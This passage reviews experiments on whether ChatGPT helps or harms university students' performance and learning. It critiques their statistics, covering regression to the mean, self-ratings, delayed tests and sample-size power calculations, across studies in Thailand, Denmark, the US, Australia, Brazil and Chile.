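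The strongest evidence for the grade effect comes from a second regression, which models only whether each student improved. Each additional grade point lowered the chance of improving in writing by 17 percentage points, with a standard error of 7. Since 66 percent of all students improved, the regression predicts that 49 percent of those with a 4.00 would improve. If ChatGPT made no difference to these students, about half would score higher with it by chance, so this result also suggests a gain near zero.

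Econometrics grades may matter when GPAX does not because they are a better measure of ability in economics, Nakavachara and colleagues suggest. GPAX includes general education courses. It also varied little in this sample (SD 0.33), which makes any effect hard to detect. If econometrics grades reflect relevant ability, they should matter at least as much for regressions in Stata as for summaries in Thai. The coefficient for the quantitative task is also negative, but its interval is too wide to show whether they do.

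### Students who did not improve

In writing, 41 of the 121 students (34 percent) scored no higher with ChatGPT than without it, and on the quantitative tasks 51 students (42 percent) scored no higher. These percentages don't measure the share of students whom ChatGPT didn't help, because a student's two scores would differ even if ChatGPT had no effect. The questions, the student's concentration and the graders' judgment all differed between the two scores.

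If ChatGPT raised every student's writing score by exactly 0.43 points, and all other variation in the score differences was normally distributed noise, about 41 percent of students would still score lower with ChatGPT than without it. This is because the differences had an SD of 1.98, which puts zero 0.22 SDs (0.43/1.98) below the average. On the quantitative tasks, the same calculation puts zero 0.45 SDs (1.65/3.67) below the average, so about 33 percent would score lower.

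| | Students who did not improve | Expected if everyone gained equally |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 41 (34%) | 50 (41%) |
| Mathematics and data analysis | 51 (42%) | 40 (33%) |

In writing, fewer students failed to improve than expected if ChatGPT had helped everyone equally. On the quantitative tasks, about eleven more students failed to improve than expected. Students who scored zero both times may account for some of these eleven, because they count as not improving and the bell curve used to calculate the expected number doesn't allow for tied scores.

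The figures don't show that everyone gained equally, either. Suppose ChatGPT's true effect varied among students with an SD of 1 point around the average of 0.43, so that it lowered the writing scores of a third of them. If the noise was a little smaller than it would be with equal gains, the score differences would still have an SD of 1.98, and about 41 percent of students would still fail to improve. The 41 percent figure therefore can't show whether ChatGPT harmed a third of the students or none of them. It does describe what happened in these sessions, and it gives a rough estimate of how often a similar student would score no higher with ChatGPT on one short task.

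The scores must have been very noisy, because students' scores in one session barely predicted their scores in the other (the correlations were 0.09 in writing and 0.22 on the quantitative tasks). Unequal task sets may be part of the reason, but even if one writing set was a full point easier, the correlation on equally hard sets would have been only about 0.22. Some indirect evidence suggests that the sets did differ. The regressions account for 27 percent of the variation in writing gains and 31 percent in quantitative gains, yet none of the grades and ratings explains much on its own. The group a student was in may account for a good part of the rest of the explained variation, as it would if the sets were unequal. In that case, some students were counted as not improving because they had ChatGPT for the harder set.

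To find out which students benefit, researchers would have to repeat the comparison for each student. *Response heterogeneity*, an article on personalized medicine, recommends trials in which every patient receives both the treatment and the placebo more than once. A patient who does better on the drug both times is more likely to be responding to it. Such trials are rare in medicine because they take so long, but students could feasibly complete four or six 20-minute writing sessions. The Thai students had four sessions, but only two of each kind.

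*How to Construct, Conduct and Analyze an Exercise Training Study?* describes a less demanding method, which is to check whether changes vary more among people who received the treatment than among people who didn't. The Thai experiment doesn't allow this comparison because it had no group that worked twice without ChatGPT. However, the spread of scores was the same with and without ChatGPT in writing (1.47) and almost the same on the quantitative tasks (2.97 and 2.91). Either gains varied little between students, or weaker students gained more, by just enough to offset the variation that uneven gains would otherwise add to the scores.

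### Regression to the mean

Many studies of who benefits from AI rank students by a score earned without it and then measure how much each improved. Regression to the mean makes this misleading. A high score usually reflects both ability and luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next task.

Suppose marks average 5 on each of two tasks, and each additional point on the first goes with 0.4 more points on the second. Students who got 8 on the first task will then average 6.2 on the second, and students who got 2 will average 3.8. The stronger students lose 1.8 points and the weaker students gain 1.8, although nobody has used a chatbot. The same thing happens in ordinary exams, where students who were lucky on a midterm tend to score lower on the final. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) models a course with a midterm and a final, where the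 difference between a student's two scores has an SD of 9.9 points in an ordinary year.

Crossover studies have the same problem if researchers compare each student's gain with their score without ChatGPT, because that score is subtracted to calculate the gain. If scores with and without ChatGPT have the same spread and a correlation of r, and the tool helps everyone equally, the correlation between gain and unaided score is −√((1 − r)/2). In the Thai study's writing task, r was 0.09, which gives −0.67. A chart of gains against unaided scores would slope steeply downward and seem to show that ChatGPT helps weaker students and harms stronger ones. Nakavachara and colleagues avoided this by comparing gains with grades, which are not used to calculate the gain.

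In an experiment with children, the link between prior skill and gains from AI depended on how skill was measured. In *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026), 38 children made up stories with and without an AI system. The third who did best without AI scored 0.29 points lower with it. Among children who worked without AI first, gains had a correlation of −0.60 with unaided scores, about what chance would produce if scores with and without AI were weakly related. Gains had a weaker correlation, −0.34, with the children's ratings of their own writing ability, which aren't affected by the same luck. That correlation was still statistically significant, but the researchers warn that they can't fully rule out regression to the mean.

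### The exam experiment at Aarhus

*Leveling Up or Leveling Down?* (Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that ChatGPT harms good students. The researchers recruited participants, almost all of them students, through a laboratory at Aarhus University in Denmark in October and November 2023. The analysis covers 141 people.

Participants watched a 13-minute video about a company trying to motivate its staff. They then had 22 minutes to answer a question about it without a chatbot, and another 22 minutes to answer a second question, on how to motivate teamwork. For the second question, some had a chatbot running GPT-4 and the others had only the internet. Everyone could read a transcript of the video but not copy from it, so the chatbot's only information about the video was what a participant typed in. Two of the researchers, with long experience of marking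 such exams, graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| | First task | Second task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on second task | 5.62 | 5.48 | −0.14 |
| No chatbot | 4.63 | 4.32 | −0.31 |

The group with the chatbot scored 1.16 points higher on the second task, but it had already scored 0.99 points higher on the first, before anyone had a chatbot. If the researchers had assigned people individually, an initial gap that large would have occurred by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But they assigned whole sessions of 24 people, only about six in total, so the groups could easily end up unequal if some sessions drew stronger students than others.

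Bergenholtz and colleagues adjusted for first-task scores and estimated that the chatbot added 0.82 points, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.41. In their regression, each extra point on the first task goes with 0.37 more points on the second. The chatbot group scored 0.99 points higher on the first task, so the adjustment removes only about 0.37 points (0.37 × 0.99) of the second-task difference between the groups. This is the right amount if the chatbot group was merely lucky on the first task. If that group contained better students, their whole advantage would carry over to the second task, and the better estimate would be the difference between the two groups' changes in score, which is only 0.17 points. The true effect could lie anywhere between these estimates, and the published standard errors don't account for assignment by session.

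### Did the strong students lose?

Bergenholtz and colleagues called participants weak if they scored 5 or less on the first task and strong if they scored higher. Among those with the chatbot, weak students improved from the first task to the second and strong students declined. Both changes were highly significant. The researchers conclude that the chatbot helped weak students perform better and hindered strong ones.

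Both changes are what regression to the mean would produce, so the comparison that matters is between people with and without the chatbot on the second task. The averages follow from the published regression:

| First-task result | No chatbot | Chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (above 5) | 5.77 | 5.58 | −0.19 |
| Weak (5 or less) | 3.83 | 5.43 | +1.60 |

Strong students without the chatbot also did worse on the second task. They averaged 5.77, although all of them had scored at least 6 on the first task if marks were whole numbers. Strong students with the chatbot did about as well as those without it (Bergenholtz and colleagues report p = 0.939). But each group had only about 30 strong students, and the regression interval for the difference runs from −1.06 to 0.69 points, which would include a loss of half an SD.

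The gap in first-task marks could also have hidden a loss among strong students. If the chatbot group really was better by 0.99 points, its students should have outscored others with the same first-task mark by about (1 − 0.37) × 0.99, or 0.62 points, even without the chatbot. Subtracting this from both rows gives an effect of −0.81 for strong students and +0.98 for weak ones. This is a better argument for the researchers' conclusion than the one they give, but it depends on the whole gap reflecting a real difference between the groups, and nobody can tell how much of it did.

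This correction shifts both rows equally, so it doesn't change the difference between the two groups' gains, which is 1.79 points with a standard error of 0.60. That difference is good evidence that weak students benefited more than strong ones, though it depends somewhat on where one divides the groups. With a cutoff of 6 it shrinks, and with 4 or 7 it is no longer significant, although the direction stays the same. Weak students in the chatbot group may also have been less weak to begin with, since that group's average was higher.

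Bergenholtz and colleagues also interviewed 18 students who had used the chatbot, within a day of the session. The seven weak students often said that the first task had overwhelmed them and that the chatbot gave them a structure and something to write. Most of the 11 strong students had enjoyed the first task. On the second, many had planned to use the chatbot to develop their own ideas, but it gave long, finished answers that they had too little time to evaluate. One described the result as "basically, 99% ChatGPT". The researchers argue that the chatbot reduced mental effort for weak students and increased it for strong ones, until both groups copied.

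These accounts make it plausible that the chatbot disrupted some good students, but only the comparison group can show whether those students would have scored higher without it. Copying could explain the similar averages more simply. If an answer copied from the chatbot earned about 5.5, copying would help students who would have scored 3.8 alone and hardly affect those who would have scored 5.8, regardless of what it did to their mental effort.

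Copying can't fully explain this, though. Marks on the second task varied almost as much in the chatbot group (SD 1.82) as in the other group (1.90), and they should have varied less if everyone with the chatbot had submitted much the same text. First-task marks almost stopped predicting who did well in the chatbot group, but the number of prompts may explain part of the variation. People who sent more prompts tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.27), and strong and weak students did not differ significantly in how many they sent. The typical prompt was only 15 words long.

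### Groups that don't depend on a first score

Cruces and colleagues compared adults in Argentina by education rather than by their score on a first task, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the narrower gap they found with AI. Without AI, 49.5 percent of the less educated participants and 64.7 percent of the more educated ones identified the root cause of the business problem. With AI, the figures were 84.1 and 88.1 percent. The less educated group gained 11 percentage points more, but both groups gained a lot. The gap also narrowed by about the same amount for the content of the answers (0.39 SD) and the quality of the writing (0.38 SD). AI can therefore narrow a gap in submitted work without making the stronger group worse.

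Contractor and Reyes found the opposite tendency at Middlebury. They divided students into quarters by grade average and estimated how much access to ChatGPT raised scores on the quiz right after the essay. The gain was 0.05 SD in the bottom quarter and between 0.19 and 0.29 SD in the other three. The pattern was similar when they divided students by scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, with a gain of 0.06 SD in the bottom quarter and a peak of 0.40 SD in the third. They say that AI access "may widen gaps", and they are right to be cautious, because each quarter contained about 53 students. The interval for the bottom quarter by grade average runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6 SD, which includes the estimates for all the others.

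The bottom quarter of students at Middlebury had an average grade of 3.26 and an average SAT score of 1185, around the 75th percentile of test-takers, so even they were not weak by most standards. The top two quarters had average grades of 3.88 and 3.98, a difference so small that it may reflect students' choice of courses more than their ability.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly in engineering, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. On a final exam, the ChatGPT users averaged 56 percent and the others 48 percent. The gain did not differ significantly by grade average (p = 0.59) or by score on a test taken before the study period (p = 0.2).

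Dropout makes the Texas comparison less reliable, since 20 people left the group without ChatGPT and only 9 left the group with it. Anand and Idan also noticed that, of the students who studied without ChatGPT, those with the lowest first scores improved the most. They think these students had more obvious gaps to fill. That may be true, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

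### What a self-rating measures

Students who rated their digital skills higher gained more on the Thai quantitative tasks, and no other characteristic was associated with larger gains. The average gain was 1.65 points. For students who were average in other respects, the predicted gain rises from 0.1 points at a self-rating of 1 to 2.9 points at a self-rating of 5. Nakavachara and colleagues suggest that general digital competence helps people work with any program, including ChatGPT, however often they use it.

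A student's self-rating from 1 to 5 reflects their skill, but also their confidence and the people they compare themselves with. A student whose friends all write software may choose 2, while an equally skilled student whose friends avoid computers chooses 4. "Digital skills" could also mean anything from formatting a document to programming, so students who choose the same number may be rating different skills.

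Another problem is that the students in Thailand rated their skills after all four sessions. Someone who had just produced a working Stata regression with ChatGPT may have felt better about their digital skills than someone who had spent 20 minutes on error messages. If so, the gain raised the rating, and the rating can't be used to predict who will benefit. A questionnaire before the first session would have avoided this. Grades are safer because the sessions can't change them.

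The accuracy of self-ratings varies with the subject and the people rating themselves. Before the study period, Anand and Idan asked students in Texas to rate their own knowledge. The correlation between these ratings and test scores was 0.71 for machine learning and 0.60 for language models. *Digital Competence Among Older Adults* compared self-ratings with practical tests for 51 older Romanians and found that most overestimated their skills, but only in three of the six areas tested. Economics students probably judge their computer skills more accurately than this group, but nobody tested the Thai students.

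Random errors in a rating usually make its effect look smaller than it is. If the Thai ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with actual skill, random error would roughly halve the coefficient, because 0.7² is about 0.5. Errors that come from confidence have less predictable effects. Confident students might be quicker to try ChatGPT's suggestions, and a regression would attribute any resulting benefit to their digital skills.

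Skill with chatbots specifically might be a better predictor. Anand and Idan found that students who were good at prompting a model and checking its answers gained more from ChatGPT. But they first list this skill as one that students assessed themselves, and later state that they inferred it from behavior and did not ask students to rate it, which makes the result hard to interpret. Contractor and Reyes used self-ratings of AI proficiency and found no systematic relationship with gains in essay quality.

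Students can also misjudge how much ChatGPT helps. At Middlebury, access to it raised quiz scores but didn't change students' ratings of their own knowledge. Students who had studied without it thought it would have raised their score on a later test by 25 percentage points, while those who had used it estimated their gain at about 4 points, close to the measured effect of 5.

### Why the studies disagree

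The experiments differ most in what the researchers graded. In Thailand, Aarhus and Argentina, they graded work done with AI, and a weak student can hand in a good answer without understanding it. The Middlebury and Texas students took a test without ChatGPT, where having copied an answer earlier doesn't help. A student who knows little about a subject may also struggle to ask good questions or notice a poor explanation. ChatGPT could therefore narrow the gap between weaker and stronger students on assignments while widening it in what they learn, though no single experiment here has shown both.

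The studies also define strong students differently. An econometrics grade reflects a semester of work in one subject, and a grade average covers subjects from statistics to literature. Students at Aarhus were classified by how well they did on a first task that took 22 minutes. A task that short is a noisy measure of ability, so some of the students counted as strong were ordinary students who happened to do well on it. Kim and Moon did not report their Korean results by ability.

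Bergenholtz and colleagues explain this differently. They think everyone can benefit when a task is well defined, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment with professionals, because the chatbot's answer needs little further work. When people have to work out what the problem is, they must also judge and adapt the chatbot's answer. Under time pressure, this extra work may outweigh the chatbot's benefits for strong students. With more time, the researchers expect strong students to benefit most.

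The experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs fits the last part of this theory. Stronger entrepreneurs asked narrow questions and got advice they could carry out, while weaker ones asked vague questions and got advice they couldn't use. But the entrepreneurs were running real businesses over a much longer period, so their situation differed from a Danish exam in many ways besides time pressure. To test the theory, researchers would have to give the same students clear and unclear tasks, each with a short and a long time limit, and rank the students by something other than their first answer.

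## What students can do once ChatGPT is taken away

If ChatGPT wrote the good parts of an essay, the higher score reflects the chatbot's ability rather than the student's. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment in which learners aged 10 to 17 wrote Python with an AI code generator. During training, they did 1.67 standard deviations better than learners without it, but the two groups scored about the same on a test without the tool immediately afterward.

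The Thai experiment can't resolve this objection, because every student used ChatGPT and nobody took a later test. Other researchers have tested university students without ChatGPT, after anything from a few minutes to a semester. Their results range from a modest gain at Middlebury to large losses in Sydney and Brazil.

### Middlebury students a week later

About a week after the first session, 205 of the 211 Middlebury students came back. They answered ten multiple-choice questions on their topic and had 20 minutes to write another essay, without AI, notes or the web. Nobody had told them to expect more tests, and only 5 percent had looked anything up in between.

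Students who had access to ChatGPT in the first session scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 50 percent. The difference is 0.21 SD, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.44 SD. On the quiz right after the first essay, it was 0.28 SD.

These figures come from Contractor and Reyes's October 2026 revision. In their July version, they reported a later gain of 0.27 SD, with an interval that excluded zero. The revision includes one more student and adjusts for a slightly different set of characteristics. Both estimates are positive, but a result that stops being significant after such small changes is not strong evidence by itself.

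The later essays were also better, by 0.24 SD in the revision and 0.20 SD in July. If the standard error is still about 0.14 SD, as it was in July, this interval also just includes zero. In July, the clearest gains were in style and relevance, and in October the largest were in style and use of evidence, so it is hard to say which qualities improved. (The revision also doubles the estimated gain for essays written with ChatGPT, from 0.17 to 0.34 SD.)

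The quiz in the first session was meant to be unaided, but some students admitted breaking the rules, and those with access to ChatGPT were 9.6 percentage points more likely to do so. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Leaving out the students who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Proctors saw no violations in the second session and no student reported any, so the smaller gain measured a week later is more trustworthy.

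### Asking for explanations or for finished text

The July version also gives results by how students used ChatGPT. These estimates, in SDs, compare each kind of user with all the students who had no AI:

| Use of ChatGPT | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it do at least some of the work | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Asked for explanations or feedback | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

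Students who had ChatGPT write for them no longer had an advantage in essay quality, while students who wanted explanations kept more of their gains. But even the first group did no worse on the tests than students without AI. The differences between the two rows a week later, 0.10 and 0.20 SD, are also about the size of the standard errors of the individual estimates.

Random assignment determined who could use ChatGPT, but students chose what to ask it, so those who asked for a draft may have differed from those who asked for explanations. If the students who asked for a draft would have scored 0.2 SD below average on the later test without any AI, then ChatGPT would have raised their scores by 0.39 SD, not 0.19 SD. That is more than the estimate for students who asked for explanations. The group without AI presumably included the same kinds of students, but nobody knows which of them would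 have asked for a draft.

The classification is also uncertain. In July, Contractor and Reyes counted 32 percent of users as only having work done for them and 8 percent as also getting explanations. In their October revision, the figures were 9 and 27 percent. About 70 students used ChatGPT, so the first group shrank to six or seven people. The revision reports that these students did worse than the other users on every measure a week later, but they are too few to establish a pattern. Students who got both drafts and explanations scored higher on both tests than students without AI.

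### Lower recall in Sydney and Brazil

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) found a clear loss among first-year computer science students at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. The students had up to 30 minutes to complete three short programs in C. The analysis covers 29 students who had ChatGPT but no search engine and 26 who had Google with its AI features switched off.

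The ChatGPT group scored 89 percent on the programs and the Google group 69 percent. Everyone then answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and the ChatGPT group scored 41 percent and the Google group 53 percent. Two days later, they scored 39 and 52 percent on the same questions. The interval for that last gap runs from about 4 to 22 percentage points.

The questions covered programming in general and the code that students had submitted. Immediately after the session, 85 percent of the Google group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 percent of the ChatGPT group. About half of the ChatGPT users had pasted in the task and accepted the answer, so they had little to remember. The ChatGPT group seemed aware of this, since they regarded only 45 percent of their submitted code as their own, compared with 81 percent in the Google group.

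Bergh and Vassar found good evidence that students remembered less about the assignment. But they did not ask anyone to write a new program without help, so their result doesn't show whether the students had become worse at programming, or by how much.

The other 14 ChatGPT users wrote code themselves and used the chatbot to check it or find mistakes. The paper doesn't compare their recall with that of the students who pasted. One student asked ChatGPT for hints instead of solutions, but the conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time before finishing the second program.

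Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* tested students after a much longer delay. In late 2024, 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, and the rest were told to avoid all chatbots. About 45 days later, 85 of the 120 students took a surprise test with 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5 percent and the other group 68.5 percent, a difference of 0.68 SD with an interval from 0.24 to 1.12.

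Almost the same number of students dropped out of each group before the test, 17 and 18, but they may have been different kinds of students. Barcaui also didn't check whether the comparison group really avoided AI. If some of them used it, the comparison probably understates the loss in test scores. Each student was assigned one topic, but the test covered the whole set, so many questions may have been about topics that a student had only heard classmates present.

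Nobody in Barcaui's experiment took a test right after the talks, so it can't support the paper's conclusion that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. The paper's forgetting curves start both groups at 100 percent without measuring what they had learned. In Sydney, where students took the same test twice, the gap between the groups was there on the first test and did not grow significantly by the second. Students who use ChatGPT may learn less and then forget at the ordinary rate.

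### Trials that lasted a whole course

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in fall 2025. They randomly chose which instructors' classes would get an AI tutor on the course website. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and used materials the instructor had selected. Students in all the classes could presumably still use ordinary ChatGPT.

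Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the tutor than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimated drop was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college as for other students. Participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was also 0.90 SD lower in classes with the tutor.

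A course grade differs from a score on an unaided test. If quizzes and assignments count toward it, students who skip them get lower grades even if they know the material. The result is also less certain than one would expect from a trial of 2,379 students, because a few strict graders among the 30 instructors could shift it.

About 74 percent of requests to the Maryland tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and under 1 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. These categories don't distinguish students who wanted to understand an answer from those who only wanted the answer. But the small share of practice requests makes it doubtful that tying a tutor to course materials is enough to get students to practice. In the trial across 19 universities, however, tools that instructors designed themselves raised scores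 on unaided exams.

A smaller comparison found no difference in exam scores. According to UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*, Christian Rojas taught the same antitrust economics course to two classes at the university. He encouraged one class of 29 students to use tools such as ChatGPT, gave them guidance on using them, and required them to disclose their use. The other class of 28 could not use AI but got similar study support. Both classes took their exams on paper, without notes or technology.

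With classes this small, the margin of error would be about half a standard deviation even if Rojas had assigned students individually, so the equal scores are compatible with a gain like Middlebury's or a loss like Maryland's. He also gave AI to the afternoon class because afternoon classes had tended to do slightly worse. Students with AI reported spending less time on homework and exam preparation, so they may have learned as much in fewer hours.

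In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built a version of ChatGPT for an econometrics course in Chile, using ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions. All students could use it, along with any other chatbot, so neither of his two experiments compares students who had access to AI with students who didn't.

Before the midterm, Gallegos sent a random third of the students three messages encouraging them to try the assistant. The messages raised the share who used it by 11 percentage points but did not improve grades. Gallegos concludes that whether students use the assistant matters less than how they use it. But the messages changed too few students' behavior to test this. If using the assistant improved a student's score by 0.3 SD, the messages would raise the average of the group that received them by only about 0.03 SD (0.11 × 0.3), which is far too little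 to detect among 303 students.

Before the final exam, Gallegos randomized the students again and sent about half of them three emails on how to learn with the assistant, including prompts for step-by-step tutoring, practice questions and feedback. These students scored 0.21 SD higher than the rest and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass. They did better on open questions, but there was no detectable difference on multiple-choice ones.

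This is better evidence for guidance than the Middlebury comparison, because students were randomly assigned to receive it. It is less clear how the guidance worked. It raised the share of students who used the assistant like a tutor by only 10 percentage points. If those additional students accounted for the whole gain, each would have improved by about 2 SD, which is hard to believe. The emails may also have led students to practice more, with or without the assistant, and some of the measured gain may be due to chance.

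### The average of 14 experiments

In their October revision, Contractor and Reyes combine 24 estimates from 14 experiments by other researchers. In each, some students learned with an AI tool and others without, and everyone then took a test without AI. The average gain is 0.19 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. (The July version gave 0.18 SD, but included four estimates from Middlebury.)

That interval describes only the average, and results vary much more between individual experiments. Among the 13 experiments in the July version, they range from −0.19 SD for Turkish high-school students who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 to 0.86 SD for undergraduates who studied construction engineering with guidance on prompting. Five of the 13 involved school-age learners. Some tested ordinary ChatGPT, while others tested tutors with special instructions or teacher-led lessons. The average is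 therefore a poor predictor of the effect on a university student who uses ChatGPT to write an essay.

The average also depends on which experiments are included. Barcaui's is missing from the July list, although it appears to meet the criteria, and the Sydney study came out later. If every experiment counted equally, adding these two losses of about 0.7 SD each to the 14 studies would cut the average from 0.19 to 0.08 SD. The real change would probably be smaller, since small experiments usually get less weight.

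### What separates gains from losses

The experiments differ in what each group could use and in how long students worked:

| Place | Group with AI | Comparison group | Time with AI | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury | ChatGPT and the web | The web | About the same | +0.21 SD |
| Sydney | ChatGPT, no search engine | Google without AI | 32% less | −0.77 SD |
| Brazil | ChatGPT | No chatbots | 45% less | −0.68 SD |
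| Maryland | Course tutor | No course tutor | Less activity on course site | −0.37 SD (course grade) |
| Massachusetts | ChatGPT and similar tools, with guidance | AI banned | Less, by students' own account | No measurable difference |
| Chile | Course assistant, with guidance | Same assistant, no guidance | Not reported | +0.21 SD |

In Sydney, students with ChatGPT worked for an average of 16 minutes, and those without it worked for 24. In Brazil, the figures were 3.2 and 5.8 hours. At Middlebury, where students gained nothing by finishing early, both groups spent almost the same time and those with ChatGPT learned slightly more. ChatGPT may help students learn more per minute but also give them a reason to stop sooner.

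Barcaui adjusted for how long students studied, which reduced the loss from 11 to 6.5 percentage points, and concluded that ChatGPT does harm beyond the lost study time. Bergh and Vassar declined to make this adjustment, with good reason, because ChatGPT itself changed how long students worked. A student who had ChatGPT and still studied for five hours may be unusually keen or unusually confused, so comparing that student with an ordinary one who studied for five hours without it loses the benefit of random assignment.

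Lost time probably doesn't explain everything. In the 30-minute sessions run by Zhi and colleagues, people who had a chatbot throughout remembered less of what they had read than people without one.

Students' reasons for working may matter too. The Middlebury students knew their main task was to learn and that a test would follow. The Sydney session imitated a homework assignment, and the test in Brazil came as a surprise. A student who expects only to hand in a program has less reason to study ChatGPT's answer. None of these experiments varied what students expected, so this is a guess.

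The design of the tool has had a more direct test. Contractor and Reyes list five experiments that randomly assigned students to one of two versions of AI help or to none. In one, with physics students at a Chinese high school, the gains were small and not significant, whether students chose the type of AI feedback themselves or the system chose it. In the other four, the gains over students without AI, on tests that everyone took unaided, were:

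| Students | Freer version | More guided or restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish high schools, mathematics | −0.19 SD (GPT-4) | −0.01 SD (GPT-4 that withheld direct answers) |
| Undergraduates, construction engineering | 0.09 SD (AI assistant) | 0.86 SD (assistant with a prompting framework) |
| Berlin, microeconomics | 0.34 SD (tutor available throughout) | 0.13 SD (tutor after ten minutes of reading) |
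| Munich, programming | −0.01 SD (ChatGPT) | −0.07 SD (tutor built for the course) |

Contractor and Reyes argue that losses tend to occur when AI can do the practice for the learner, and gains when it acts as a coach. The experiments in Turkey, in Chile and in construction engineering fit this view. In Berlin, however, students did at least as well when they could use the tutor from the start. In Munich, both tools improved students' work on the programming exercise, but neither group using them scored higher on the test than the students without AI.

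## What a sample of about 120 students can and cannot show

Researchers who give ChatGPT to 60 students and withhold it from 60 others will usually detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations (SD) but will usually miss one of 0.2 SD. Many estimates for students lie between these two figures. With the same number of students, researchers can detect smaller effects by using a crossover design. Even so, the Thai experiment was slightly too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found in writing, and far too small to establish which students gain most.

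### The minimum detectable effect

If scores are equally spread out in both groups, the standard error of the difference between 60 students and 60 others is √(1/60 + 1/60), or 0.18 SD. An estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 0.36 SD. But if the true effect were exactly 0.36 SD, half of all such experiments would produce a smaller estimate and miss it. For 80 percent of estimates to pass the threshold, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for researchers who run randomized trials, adds the two multiples together:

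minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

This gives 2.8 × 0.18, or about 0.5 SD. (J-PAL uses slightly larger multiples for small samples, but with 120 students the difference is negligible.)

A study's power is its chance of producing a significant result when a true effect of a given size exists. If ChatGPT raises scores by 0.2 SD, this experiment's power is about 20 percent. About four out of five such experiments would report no significant difference, and a careless reader might wrongly conclude that ChatGPT has no effect on scores.

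When some students with access to ChatGPT don't use it, a small experiment is even less likely to detect its effect. If only 70 percent use it, it has to raise their scores by about 0.73 standard deviations for the experiment to detect the effect reliably. The researchers could instead make up for the non-users by recruiting twice as many students.

### What a crossover design gains

In a crossover design, the standard error of the average score difference is

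SD × √(2 × (1 − r)/n)

where n is the number of students and r is the correlation between a student's two scores. The table gives the number of students that each design needs for 80 percent power:

| True effect | Two groups, in total | Crossover, r = 0.09 | Crossover, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 125 | 57 | 31 |
| 0.3 SD | 348 | 159 | 87 |
| 0.2 SD | 784 | 357 | 196 |
| 0.1 SD | 3,136 | 1,427 | 784 |

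The Thai writing scores imply a correlation of 0.09 between a student's scores on the two tasks. At that level, the crossover design still needs fewer than half as many students as a design with one task per student, but mainly because each student does two tasks. If the correlation were zero, both designs would need the same number of graded answers, and the crossover's only advantage would be having fewer students to recruit.

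For the Thai writing tasks, the standard error was 0.18 points, so the minimum detectable effect was 2.8 × 0.18, or 0.50 points out of 10. This is the true effect that an experiment of this size would detect 80% of the time. The estimate of 0.43 points is smaller but still significant, because the threshold for significance is about 0.36 points. If the true effect is 0.43 points, about a third of exact repeats would fail to produce a significant result. An experiment would need 166 students to reduce that to a fifth.

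Nakavachara and colleagues found an effect of 1.65 points on the quantitative tasks, where the minimum detectable effect was 0.93 points, so a sample of 121 students was more than large enough to detect it.

### Why comparing subgroups takes so many more students

Suppose researchers divide the 121 Thai students into a stronger and a weaker half and compare their writing gains. Each half has only about 60 students, so the standard error of its average gain rises from 0.18 to about 0.25 points. The difference between the halves combines both errors, so its standard error is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or 0.36 points. This is twice the standard error of the overall average, which makes the minimum detectable difference one point.

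The number of students needed rises with the square of the standard error. If 166 students are enough to detect an average gain of 0.43 points, it takes about 665 to detect a difference of 0.43 points between the gains of two halves of the sample. That would be an extreme difference, such as one half gaining 0.65 points and the other 0.22. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 2,660 students.

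A regression on grades can also detect only large effects. The standard error for econometrics grades was 0.30 points, so the minimum detectable effect was about 0.83 points per grade point. At that rate, a student with a 4.00 would gain 1.66 points less than a student with a 2.00, which is almost four times the average writing gain. The actual estimate was smaller, at 0.54 points per grade point.

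The quantitative gain of the 18 students who used ChatGPT at least two hours a week would have had to differ from other students' by at least 2.9 points for the regression to detect the difference. Even if regular use had eliminated the average gain of 1.65 points, the regression would probably not have detected it.

### Fourteen coefficients, two of them significant

The two basic Thai regressions, one for each kind of task, contain 14 coefficients for sex, grades and self-rated skills. If none of these characteristics mattered, one would still expect 1.4 of them to be significant at the 10 percent level. Nakavachara and colleagues found two, the econometrics grade in writing and digital skills in the quantitative tasks. If the 14 tests were independent, chance alone would produce two or more about 42 percent of the time. (They are not quite independent, because students with good econometrics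 grades also tend to have good overall grades.)

For each kind of task, the paper also compares eight average characteristics of students who improved with those of students who did not. One of these 16 comparisons was significant at the 10 percent level. In that comparison, students who did not improve in writing had an average econometrics grade of 3.17, compared with 2.91 for those who did.

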